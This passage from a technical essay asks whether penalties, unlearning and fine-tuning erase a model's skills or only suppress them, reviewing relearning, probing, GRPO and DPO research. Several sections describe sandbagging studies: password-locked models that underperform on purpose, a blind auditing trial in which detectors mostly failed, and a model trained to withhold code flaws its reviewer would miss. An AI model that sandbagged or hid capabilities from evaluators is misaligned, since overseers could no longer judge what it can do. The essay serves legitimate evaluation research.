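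Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show that recovery can be misleading without a control. They studied image classifiers after unlearning had removed their ability to recognise one class, such as one kind of animal. A brief update to the final layer, using no pictures of the missing class, raised one group's average accuracy on that class from 0% to 32%. Controls that had never seen the class rose from 0% to 33%, because what they had learned about the other nine classes helped them identify the tenth. The first group's rise is therefore not evidence that it had kept any of the old skill. Classifiers unlearned with a different method rose from about 1% to 96%, and only the part of that rise beyond the control's is evidence that some of the old skill remained.

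The comparison does not always give the same result, even for one method of unlearning. *UNO* (2025) reports that in a similar test of image generators, every model unlearned on handwritten digits regained less than the control after 50 retraining steps, while every model unlearned on celebrity faces regained more.

The penalised model and the control need to be retrained with the same data, step size and method of updating the weights. Otherwise, an effect of the retraining setup could be mistaken for savings. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) notes that step size affects how well a relearning measure distinguishes between methods. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), language models recovered forgotten material faster when retraining adjusted a small set of added weights than when it adjusted all of them. Retraining text with a similar sentence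 structure also helped more than text on a similar topic.

Retraining results are also hard to compare when models start at different accuracies. If retraining raises one model from 10% to 60% accuracy and another from 40% to 60%, the first has gained more, but both end with the same skill. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that have nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

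Testers can retrain the model on unrelated text to try to avoid teaching it the skill. *BLUR* (2025) reports that scores on forgotten material rose even when the retraining text was only loosely related to it, and that meaningless filler text could improve them slightly. Such text is very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. But the scores measured how many words the new answers shared with the model's original answers, and benchmark scores like these can overstate recovery.

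If retraining fails to restore a skill, the cause may be poor training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good example often restored most of a hidden skill in tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from a weaker model often left performance well below the level reached with the password, no matter how many they used. An evaluator who saw only that result might conclude that the skill had degraded, when the examples were just too poor to restore it.

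How a model learned to hide a skill also affects how hard the skill is to recover. In a toy task, models that had learned to hide a skill from the outset needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to hide it in later fine-tuning, though both still had the skill. The number of training steps needed to recover a skill therefore reflects how strongly the model suppresses it, as well as how much of it survives.

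### Reading representations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains to read some feature of the input from a network's representations. For the chess network, an evaluator could record its representations of thousands of positions and train a probe to tell whether castling is legal in each. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the representations contain that information.

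Even if a probe can read from a network's activations whether castling is legal, the network may not use that information. Most of the information needed is already in the position the network receives, and even a network with random weights passes on much of its input, so a probe could succeed on an untrained network. A probe with many adjustable weights could also compute part of the answer itself. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the evaluator may have probed the wrong layer, or the network may encode the information in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

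Jain and colleagues interpreted their probes for plot twists by running the same test on a model that had seen stories with twists in pretraining and on one that had not. The first model's accuracy served as an upper bound and the second's as a lower bound. If the bounds were 90% and 70%, for example, a fine-tuned model at 88% would have kept most of the detectable information. If the lower bound were 87%, the same score would be almost no evidence that it had. In the actual experiment, fine-tuning at a low learning rate removed no meaningful amount of the information, and the result was similar but weaker at a higher rate. The probes test only whether a model can recognise a twist, which is just part of being able to write one.

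### Intervening on internal activity

In an intervention, an evaluator changes or removes part of a network's internal activity and observes how the output changes. This can show whether the network uses the information that a probe has found. For example, if erasing a chess network's signal for whether castling is legal doesn't change its moves, the network probably wasn't using that signal, unless it had another copy elsewhere.

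Changing a network directly can also bring back a hidden skill. Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons, the small units that make up a network, whose removal would most improve fine-tuned models' performance on their original counting task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the counting task and reduced it on the new task. Removing neurons gives the network no examples to learn from, so most of what the skill needs must already have been there.

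The search still provides some information, because the evaluator chooses neurons by their effect on the task. Choosing ten neurons out of 1,000, for example, conveys at most about 78 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices. That is too little to specify a complicated skill but might be enough for a very simple one. Running the same search on a never-trained control would show how much the search can achieve without any hidden skill.

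If an intervention fails, the evaluator may have changed the wrong part, or the skill may depend on many parts at once. A large change can also damage the skill it was meant to reveal. Finding the right part usually requires comparing the network's activity when it shows the skill with its activity when it doesn't, which is a problem if the skill never appears. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this difficulty for password-locked models. The password would make the comparison possible, but an evaluator who knew it would not need the test. The paper's method instead uses a condition that partly brings out the skill. The paper also includes a harder test model, trained so that its internal representations as well as its answers differ when the password is missing.

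### Blind trials and harder test models

Evaluators of an ordinary model don't know in advance whether it is sandbagging, which means concealing what it can do, usually by performing badly on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reproduced that uncertainty in a blind trial led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five fine-tuned versions of the same language model. Two underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and three performed normally. Some of the five had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. Another team had to identify the underperforming versions.

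The second team used transcripts, reworded prompts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. The probes had correctly identified one underperformer, but the distracting habits also triggered them. When the rules allowed retraining, the team classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

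Retraining was the most useful method. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the underperforming models' full scores. But it sometimes raised the normal models' scores too, so an improvement did not prove that a skill had been suppressed. Retraining on tasks where the models were not underperforming did not work. Taylor and colleagues caution that skills may be easier to recover in password-locked models than in models that underperform for other reasons.

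To build a more demanding test case, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to find security flaws in code but withhold those that a weaker model, acting as its reviewer, would probably miss. Before that training, the stronger model found about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set, and the reviewer found about 8%. The final version kept withholding hard flaws under repeated questioning, and mostly still did after brief retraining on unrelated material. An evaluator who had tried only those tests could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill to find hard flaws.

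Finke and colleagues also had to show that their training had not destroyed the skill. Otherwise, they could not have used a failed recovery to judge the test. They checked whether the model's written reasoning, which the evaluators could not see, mentioned the correct flaw. A failed recovery is harder to interpret in a penalised model, which has no password and may not write out reasoning that shows the skill.

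## What a penalty does to the weights

The password-locked models learned to hide their skills by imitating poor answers. A penalty instead makes an output less likely without supplying a replacement. How much it changes the weights depends on where the penalised output comes from. On-policy training penalises outputs the current model has just produced, while other methods penalise stored examples that it might never produce.

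### The push on a single token

When a model picks its next token, the probability of token *y* is

π<sub>y</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>y</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>v</sub> e<sup>z<sub>v</sub></sup>,

where *z* is a token's logit and the sum runs over every possible token. If the model produces *y* and receives a score of −1, the standard update lowers the logarithm of π<sub>y</sub>. Differentiating that logarithm shows that *y*'s own logit falls in proportion to 1 − π<sub>y</sub>, and the logit of every other token *v* rises in proportion to π<sub>v</sub>. In the earlier chess calculation, with four equally likely moves, the penalty therefore lowered castling's logit by 0.75 and raised the others by 0.25 each.

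An on-policy penalty arrives only when the model produces *y*, which happens a fraction π<sub>y</sub> of the time. Averaged over many samples, the changes are proportional to

−π<sub>y</sub>(1 − π<sub>y</sub>) for the penalised token, and +π<sub>v</sub>π<sub>y</sub> for each other token.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expressions, using "negative reinforcement" to mean penalising wrong answers. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a trainer penalises the first. The average changes to their logits are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The second token gains three times as much as the third because it was already three times as likely, and the penalty carries no information about which of the two is better.

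Once training has lowered the first token's probability to 0.01, the average push is 0.0099, about 24 times weaker. Each penalty has grown from 0.4 to 0.99, but the model now produces the token so rarely that it incurs a penalty in only 1 of every 100 samples, down from 60. The average push is just as weak when the model produces the token 99% of the time, because each penalty, though frequent, moves the logit by only 0.01.

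The last part of this process is slow. In a model with just two options, each starting at 50%, on-policy penalties take about 54 units of training to lower one option to 1%, and about 450 more to lower it to 0.1%. One unit is enough small steps to add up to a step size of 1. The probability keeps shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the training time, but it never reaches zero.

### Penalties on stored examples

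A trainer can also lower the log-probability of a stored example each time it comes up in the data. The push is then 1 − π<sub>y</sub> whether or not the model would still produce the example, so it grows from 0.4 to 0.99 as the example's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.01. In the model with two options, penalizing a stored example lowers its probability to 1% in about three units of training and to 0.1% in about four.

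Supervised fine-tuning on a different answer lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to π<sub>y</sub>, the probability the model assigns to that token. The table gives the size of the decrease in each case.

| Probability of the unwanted token | On-policy penalty, on average | Penalty on a stored example | Supervised fine-tuning on another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
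| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights most when the unwanted behaviour is almost universal, whereas a penalty on stored examples changes them most when the behaviour has almost disappeared. A trainer who keeps penalising stored examples is therefore still changing the model long after its outputs look right, and those changes could damage something else.

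Practical reinforcement learning falls between on-policy and stored penalties, because trainers often make several updates with one batch of samples, and the later updates use answers from a slightly older model. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines what happens when the model has changed too much since it wrote the answers. A penalised answer may then contain a token that the current model has become very unlikely to produce. With loose limits on the updates, training collapsed. Ignoring the penalties on the tokens after the unlikely one helped, but ignoring the penalty on that token alone did not. The later tokens follow a beginning that the current model would hardly ever write, yet the penalties on them were still strong.

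*DISPO* (2026) reports a similar failure after removing a limit on penalties for tokens that had already become less likely. Accuracy fell quickly and the answers shrank towards nothing. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studies the training of search agents, which look up information over several steps, and links a breakdown in their language to penalties outweighing rewards through almost the whole run.

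In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), every run that penalised the length of wrong answers eventually collapsed, but so did one run without that penalty, so the penalty may not be the only cause. These collapses are falls in performance, and only a relearning test could show how much skill the models had lost.

### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues tested rewards and penalties separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 competition problems. One version learned only from its wrong answers, each scored −1, and another only from its right answers, each scored +1. The table gives the results on the test problems for one attempt and for 256 attempts.

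| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |

The version trained only on penalties became 12.5 percentage points more accurate on a single attempt, and it could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as before. The version trained on rewards lost nearly six points at 256 attempts. The formula helps to explain the difference. Rewarding the first token in the example above changes the three logits by +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so the reward also lowers the logit of any other token that would have led to a right answer. Penalizing a wrong token raises the logits of those alternatives.

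Penalties also brought out a skill that a model was not using. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, solves 94.5% of the same test problems on the first attempt in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its first-attempt score to 94.0%, but rewards alone did not improve it.

These results count against the idea that penalties are generally destructive. But the trainers were penalising mistakes, so every penalty favoured the skill they were testing. In the castling case, the penalty falls on the skilled move itself, and the freed probability goes to other moves. Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates with penalties alone, but not when Zhu and colleagues added rewards at a tenth of the usual weight.

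The effect of a penalty also depends on the starting model. Qwen models are good at mathematics before this training begins, so much of the probability taken from wrong answers can go to right ones. A weaker model has fewer good alternatives, and *AGPO* (2026) notes that penalties alone then provide too little signal to establish correct reasoning.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do

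Most reinforcement learning combines rewards and penalties. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher for an original model with 32 billion weights than for its trained version. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

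Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The gap also remained when they made the trained model's sampling random enough that its answers were as varied as the original's. They concluded that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but reduced the number of problems they could solve at all.

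The result from Yue and colleagues is good evidence that training narrowed the models' behaviour, but weaker evidence that it degraded a capability. Suppose training lowers a model's chance of solving a certain problem from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to under 3%, so the problem will usually count as lost, even though much of the supporting skill could still be in the weights. Yue and colleagues did not measure how quickly the trained models could relearn the lost problems.

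Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this implies about learning. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 further, but it can still concentrate the model's answers on a few favoured solutions. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss and barely lowered pass@1.

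Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the gains did not show in the total. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise recommends reporting which problems a model solved before training and lost afterwards, instead of only its final score.

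In another test, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, so every score was a penalty. Pass@256 still rose above the original model's on both hard benchmarks. This supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties on mistakes can preserve or widen the range of problems a model solves, though both groups used Qwen models.

Other researchers in 2026 argued that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range under better conditions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limit to problems the model never solves, which provide no successful reasoning to reinforce, and claims that a curriculum can overcome this limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives a reason why improving old skills might be enough to solve problems that looked impossible. A solution with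 ten steps, each of which succeeds 60% of the time, works in about 0.6% of attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the whole solution works about 35% of the time. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how much the range narrows depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

### When every sample gets the same score

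Many developers use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training algorithm compares each answer's score *r* with the rest of its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average score) / standard deviation.

Suppose a model gives two right answers, scored +1, and six wrong ones, scored −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the adjusted scores are zero and the weights don't change. A penalty on a behaviour that appears in every sample therefore has no effect. Zhu and colleagues had to switch this adjustment off because it would have turned every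 score into zero in a run with only penalties.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of a penalty's size. If one answer in a group of eight scores −1 and the rest score 0, the penalised answer's relative score is about −2.65. Raising the penalty to 9 multiplies both the answer's distance from the average and the standard deviation by nine, so the relative score stays the same.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed a scoring rule meant to stop models from guessing. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −λ, and declining to answer 0. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% when λ = 9. But when the model answers so rarely that a group of sampled responses to the same question seldom contains more than one answer, GRPO trains it towards a threshold of 50%, whatever penalty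 the developer chose.

### Chosen and rejected answers

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on stored pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, in the standard form. For one pair it is −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>) and

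m = β [ log(π(chosen) / π<sub>ref</sub>(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π<sub>ref</sub>(rejected)) ].

Here π is the current model's probability for an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a fixed reference model (usually the model before DPO), and β is a constant. The margin *m* measures how much the chosen answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began.

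Differentiating the loss gives an update that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight

β / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>).

At the start, *m* is 0 and the weight is β/2. When *m* reaches 5, the weight is about 75 times smaller, so the pair has almost stopped affecting the model. This is called saturation. It depends on the gap between two stored answers and not on the model's own outputs, unlike the fading of an on-policy penalty. A pair can therefore saturate while the model keeps producing a third, unwanted answer as often as before.

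The loss can fall almost to zero even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-probability falls by 55 for the rejected answer and by 5 for the chosen one. The margin is 0.1 × (55 − 5) = 5, so the loss is almost zero, but the model is about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer than it was at the start.

Part of the explanation is the squeezing effect, which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named in 2024. For example, a model might give a common answer a probability of 80%, a good one 15% and a rejected one 5%. A penalty on the rejected answer, with a step size of 1, changes their logits by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95. The probabilities become about 90%, 9% and 1%. The good answer's logit rose, but the common answer's logit rose so much more that the good answer lost two fifths of its probability. Ren and Sutherland used this effect to explain why chosen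 answers can become less likely when DPO continues for a long time on stored pairs. DPO also pushes up the chosen answer's probability directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

In the same year, Noam Razin and colleagues studied the fall in the chosen answer's probability, which they called likelihood displacement. They found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more reliably, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest where the network represented the chosen and rejected answers in similar ways, so that pushing one down also pushed down the other. The model may still have been able to recognise unsafe requests, even though it refused fewer of them.

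The choice of rejected answers also affects the result. Di and colleagues trained a separate model to write wrong answers with convincing reasoning. Using these as the rejected answers raised average scores by about two percentage points in a model that had already had reinforcement learning. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) instead used wrong options picked at random from medical exam questions. In two of its three models, the loss fell almost to zero after about 400 steps, yet both ended with lower accuracy than with supervised fine-tuning, so a low loss is poor evidence that training had the intended effect. The third model, which initially had the weakest medical knowledge, did better with DPO.

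### Removing an implanted habit

An unfinished research project from 2026 compared these methods on the same task. The researchers first trained three language models, each with between 3 and 20 billion weights, to answer multiple-choice questions by following a misleading cue. The cue was code revealing which answer the grader would accept, a block of data containing an answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. After this training, the models chose the answer the cue indicated almost every time. The researchers then tried to remove the habit.

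Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers reduced the habit by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning reduced it by about 13%, and DPO reduced it by about 1% in eight of its nine conditions and by 68% in the ninth. The reinforcement learning results varied so much that their average is misleading. With one model and one kind of cue, two GRPO runs removed about 80% of the habit, while a third, which differed only in its random starting conditions, removed none of it.

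The researchers traced the failed runs to identical scores. All of a model's sampled answers followed the cue, so GRPO had nothing to compare. In one check they made sampling much more random than usual, and one model still never gave a different answer in eight attempts at each of 30 questions. The table above suggests that a plain penalty would also have struggled, since its push almost vanishes when a behaviour is nearly certain. Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest in that situation. It also had the advantage of training on the same kind of questions that had created the habit, now with the correct answers.

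The project describes supervised fine-tuning as erasing the models' habit of choosing the cued answer. After fine-tuning, the models chose that answer 26% to 34% of the time on average, depending on the type of cue, compared with 33% to 44% for models that had never acquired the habit. Further training on ordinary questions usually did not bring the habit back. But this evidence is all behavioural, and a model that still associated the cue with the answer but had learned to ignore it could give the same results. Retraining the models on the habit, alongside models that never had it, would test this.

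Following a cue is also a habit, and a model that stops doing it can still read code and understand what the authority recommended. Even if training removed the habit, that would not show that supervised fine-tuning, or any other method, can remove a skill.

### How far into the network the change reaches

The argument for loss depends on the assumption that a penalty changes the computations behind a skill, and not just the choice to use it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a general reason to expect this in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He was objecting to the assumption that an agent trained with rewards will come to want reward. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded act. By the same reasoning, a penalty should weaken the computations that led to the penalised act. For castling, these would include recognising an exposed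 king as well as choosing the move.

The mathematics of training supports part of this. A penalty's effect on any weight θ is proportional to

Σ<sub>v</sub> (change in z<sub>v</sub>) × (∂z<sub>v</sub> / ∂θ),

where the second factor is how much the logit of *v* responds to a small change in that weight. Any weight that influences the logits can change, including those in early layers that detect the exposed king. Nothing in the formula confines the change to the output. However, it distributes the change according to how strongly each weight affects the logits, and does not distinguish a weight that helps to recognise a situation from one that helps to decide what to do about it.

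For example, suppose a network has only two weights. One, *w*, detects that castling is available, and the other, *a*, passes the signal on, so castling's logit is *a* × *w*. If *w* starts at 2 and *a* at 0.5, a small push down on the logit changes *a* four times as much as *w*. If the steps are very small, *w*² − *a*² stays fixed at 3.75, so *w* can never fall below √3.75, which is about 1.94, or 97% of its original value. With enough penalties, *a* becomes negative. The detector is still almost intact, but its signal now makes the network avoid castling.

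If the starting values are swapped, so that *w* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, the logit and the penalty are the same as before, but the detector's weight falls to zero while the output weight hardly changes. If training stopped at that point, the network could no longer detect whether castling was available. The two networks behave identically throughout training, but only the second loses its detector. In a real network, the detector would probably serve other moves too, and continued rewards for those moves could help preserve it. We therefore can't tell from the update formula alone whether a penalty damages a skill.

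Che and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence, from reinforcement learning with penalties. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, using the rule that penalises wrong answers and gives zero for declining. The model's first token had to be one of two, which committed it to either answering or declining. They then tested it on 500 other questions that it usually answered correctly. Within ten updates, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

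The penalties for the hard questions were responsible. In a comparison run, Che and colleagues cancelled the score-based updates from those questions and changed nothing else, and the model kept answering. The penalties spread through shared weights, as in the corridor example, but the agent there had never learned the skill. This model had already learned the answers, and the penalties made it less likely to give them without erasing the knowledge.

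The training also included a common safeguard, an extra term that discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Harding and Sharadin cite this kind of limit as a reason to expect capabilities to survive. It failed to keep the model answering, for a reason that Che and colleagues derive. Let *p* be the probability of answering, *g* the logit behind it and *g*<sub>0</sub> that logit's original value. The safeguard pulls the logit back with a force proportional to

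p(1 − p)(g − g<sub>0</sub>).

If the model originally answered 88% of the time, the safeguard's pull back toward answering is 0.5 when that rate has fallen to 50%, but only about 0.05 when it has fallen to 0.7%. The safeguard therefore weakens as the model nears silence. In the silent model, Che and colleagues measured a gradient of zero from the scores and almost zero from the safeguard.

A larger model, with 7 billion weights, also stopped answering within ten updates and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 updates. It then recovered by itself, and by the end its median probability of answering was back to nearly 100%, although it still declined some questions it could have answered. This was a single run, and the smaller model did not recover in the time available.

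These experiments clearly show a penalty suppressing the use of an ability without removing it. But the design made that outcome easy to produce, because a single choice between two tokens decided whether the model would answer. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free-form text, where training would have to change many tokens to stop the model from answering. Because the gradient faded, training also barely changed the smaller model's weights once it stopped answering, so there was little chance for its knowledge to be overwritten. A harder test would be to train a model that had stopped answering on other tasks for thousands of updates.

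## How outputs and internal representations change during fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial language, then used supervised fine-tuning on a narrower version of it for up to ten million steps. The models' outputs changed early in fine-tuning, but their internal representations of the input changed much later and for a different reason.

### A language that lost half its rules

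Each text in the artificial language is a sequence of 16 tokens generated from a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and the fourth round produces the 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six alternative rules, which work like synonyms. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the original symbol. The language allows about 11 trillion sequences, and the model saw about 128 million of them in pretraining, so it had to learn the rules rather than memorise the texts.

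Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level, and kept training the model on new sequences that used only the other three. The model could still express every symbol with the remaining rules.

Luo and colleagues measured behaviour by having the model write sequences, identifying the rules it used, and calculating what share of them were deleted rules. To measure representations, they replaced one part of a sequence with a deleted synonym. Both versions call for the same next token, so a model that still understands the deleted rule should have almost the same internal activity for both, giving a similarity close to 1. For comparison, they replaced the part with a different symbol to see how low the similarity falls when the meaning changes. They also trained a probe to read symbols from sequences with only kept rules, then tested it on sequences with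 deleted rules, so the probe could not have learned the deleted rules itself.

A third measure tested whether the model used this information. The beginning of the text contained deleted rules, but the last token followed from rules that were kept. To predict that token well, the model had to understand the deleted rules but didn't have to write them.

The share of deleted rules in the model's writing fell from one half to near zero at all four levels. The lowest level changed first, and each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. Meanwhile, the similarity stayed near 1, and the model predicted the last token almost as well as possible. Both measures began to worsen at about the same time, but only after orders of magnitude more steps.

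Prompting the model with sequences that contained deleted rules did not make it use those rules again. Given the first half of such a sequence, the model could usually interpret it, but completed it with kept rules. Much later in fine-tuning, it often wrote second halves that did not fit the first. This happened almost only when the first half contained deleted rules, which the model could no longer interpret reliably. An evaluator who relied on worked examples in the prompt would therefore have seen no deleted rules in the answers at either stage, even though the model could interpret them at the first stage and had largely lost that ability by the second.

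### A steady push and accumulated noise

The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common method of updating weights that makes each step roughly the size of the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. If every step moves a weight in the same direction, the weight travels about ηt in *t* steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the steps cancel and it travels about η√t. After 10,000 steps, these distances are about 10,000η and 100η.

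The time needed to travel a given distance *d* is therefore

t = d / η for a steady push, and t = d² / η² for accumulated noise.

If the learning rate is tripled, a change driven by a steady push takes a third of the time, and a change driven by noise takes a ninth. The figures in the table's middle row are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Learning rate | Steps until the behaviour stops | Steps until the representations erode | Ratio |
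|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 900 | 810,000 | 900 |
| Ordinary | 300 | 90,000 | 300 |
| Tripled | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

A lower learning rate slows the changes in both outputs and internal representations, but it also lengthens the period in which a model still has a skill it has stopped using.

Luo and colleagues tested the prediction with three learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. The curves for the model's writing coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate. The curves for its representations coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, as did the later part of the curves for the weights' distance from their original values. The curves did not coincide when the researchers swapped the two calculations. This is good evidence that a consistent push suppressed the behaviour while noise eroded the representations.

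The push comes from the difference between the old language and the new one. In a simplified model of the first training step, it is proportional to

p<sub>new</sub>(y | x) − p<sub>old</sub>(y | x),

the change in the probability of token *y* after context *x*. A rule near the top of the tree has only a weak statistical connection with any particular token, so the difference is smaller and the rule disappears from the model's writing later. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this derivation is strictly justified only for the lowest level, and they do not know why the same formula fits the others.

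The noise in each update came from training on only 128 random sequences at a time, which never represented the language perfectly. Later updates correct errors that make the model worse at the kept rules, because those errors raise its loss. Errors that affect only what it learned about the deleted rules don't raise the loss, so they can build up.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the model's representations of the deleted rules eroded because training kept making those rules less likely. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which makes the token less than about 1/3,000 as likely as the top token. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but the representations eroded on the same schedule as before, because the rest of the training continued.

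### Weight decay and a pull towards the original weights

Noise is not the only thing that can move weights over a long run. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The fraction is the learning rate multiplied by a coefficient λ, so weight decay takes roughly

1 / (ηλ)

steps to have a large effect. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the representations disappeared on this schedule if it was shorter than the one set by noise. If it was longer, the noise eroded them first and weight decay made little difference.

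Luo and colleagues also tried the opposite, moving each weight a small fraction of the way back towards its value before fine-tuning. A weak pull delayed the erosion of the representations, and a strong one preserved them for the whole run, although the deleted rules still almost never appeared in the model's writing. Neither weight decay nor the pull changed how quickly the rules were originally suppressed, which took only a small change in the weights.

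A pull on the weights gets stronger the further they move, whereas the safeguard in the question-answering experiments acted on the model's output probabilities and faded as the model stopped answering. A pull on the weights would suit a developer who wants to discourage a habit without damaging the skill behind it, but it would be a poor choice for someone who hopes that long training will eventually remove a dangerous skill.

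### Relearning more slowly than from scratch

The lowest-level rules complicate this account. Luo and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in fine-tuning, trained them on the original language again, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the relevant choices. For comparison, they trained a network from random weights.

Copies taken after the suppression but before the erosion relearned the three higher levels faster than the new network learned them, with the greatest advantage at the highest level. But they took longer than the new network to relearn the lowest level, even though they still represented its rules almost perfectly. Relearning savings for that level were therefore negative, so this measure could easily make a well-preserved skill look absent.

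A new network learns the lowest-level rules within very few steps, because they only specify which pairs of tokens can occur and it has never learned to avoid any of them. The fine-tuned model first has to undo a strong preference against them, which grows with training. Relearning times at every level began to rise while the representations were still almost intact.

After the erosion, only the top level was still quicker to relearn than to learn from scratch, while levels one to three took longer. These comparisons come from a single run, and a network with random weights is not an ideal control. The fine-tuned model already knew half the language, which would help it with the higher levels whether or not it remembered the deleted rules. A better control would be a model trained only on the kept half, which would have the same advantage and would also have learned that the other pairs never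 occur. Compared with that model, the fine-tuned model might save less time at the higher levels and might not look so slow at the lowest.

### A bilingual model that stopped writing French

Luo and colleagues used the better control in an experiment with real text. They trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100.

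To test whether a model still understood French during fine-tuning, researchers compared its representations of ordinary sentences with its representations of the same sentences with the words shuffled. A model that understands a language should represent the two differently. After about 100 steps, the two became more alike for French, and French context became less useful for predicting English text. Before then, a French passage on the right topic had improved the model's predictions about as much as an English one.

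Relearning slowed over the same period. When Luo and colleagues returned the model to bilingual text after 100 steps of English, its French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps, recovery took nearly as long as a model trained only on English took to learn French. The small advantage over a model never trained on French suggests that the first model had actually lost French, and had not just become more likely to produce English. The English-only model still learned French faster than a network with random weights, because learning one language helped it learn the other.

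A hundred steps amounted to about 3.3 million tokens, or one thousandth of pretraining. The period in which the model had stopped writing French but retained the ability was therefore short. With the artificial language, the corresponding period lasted orders of magnitude more steps.

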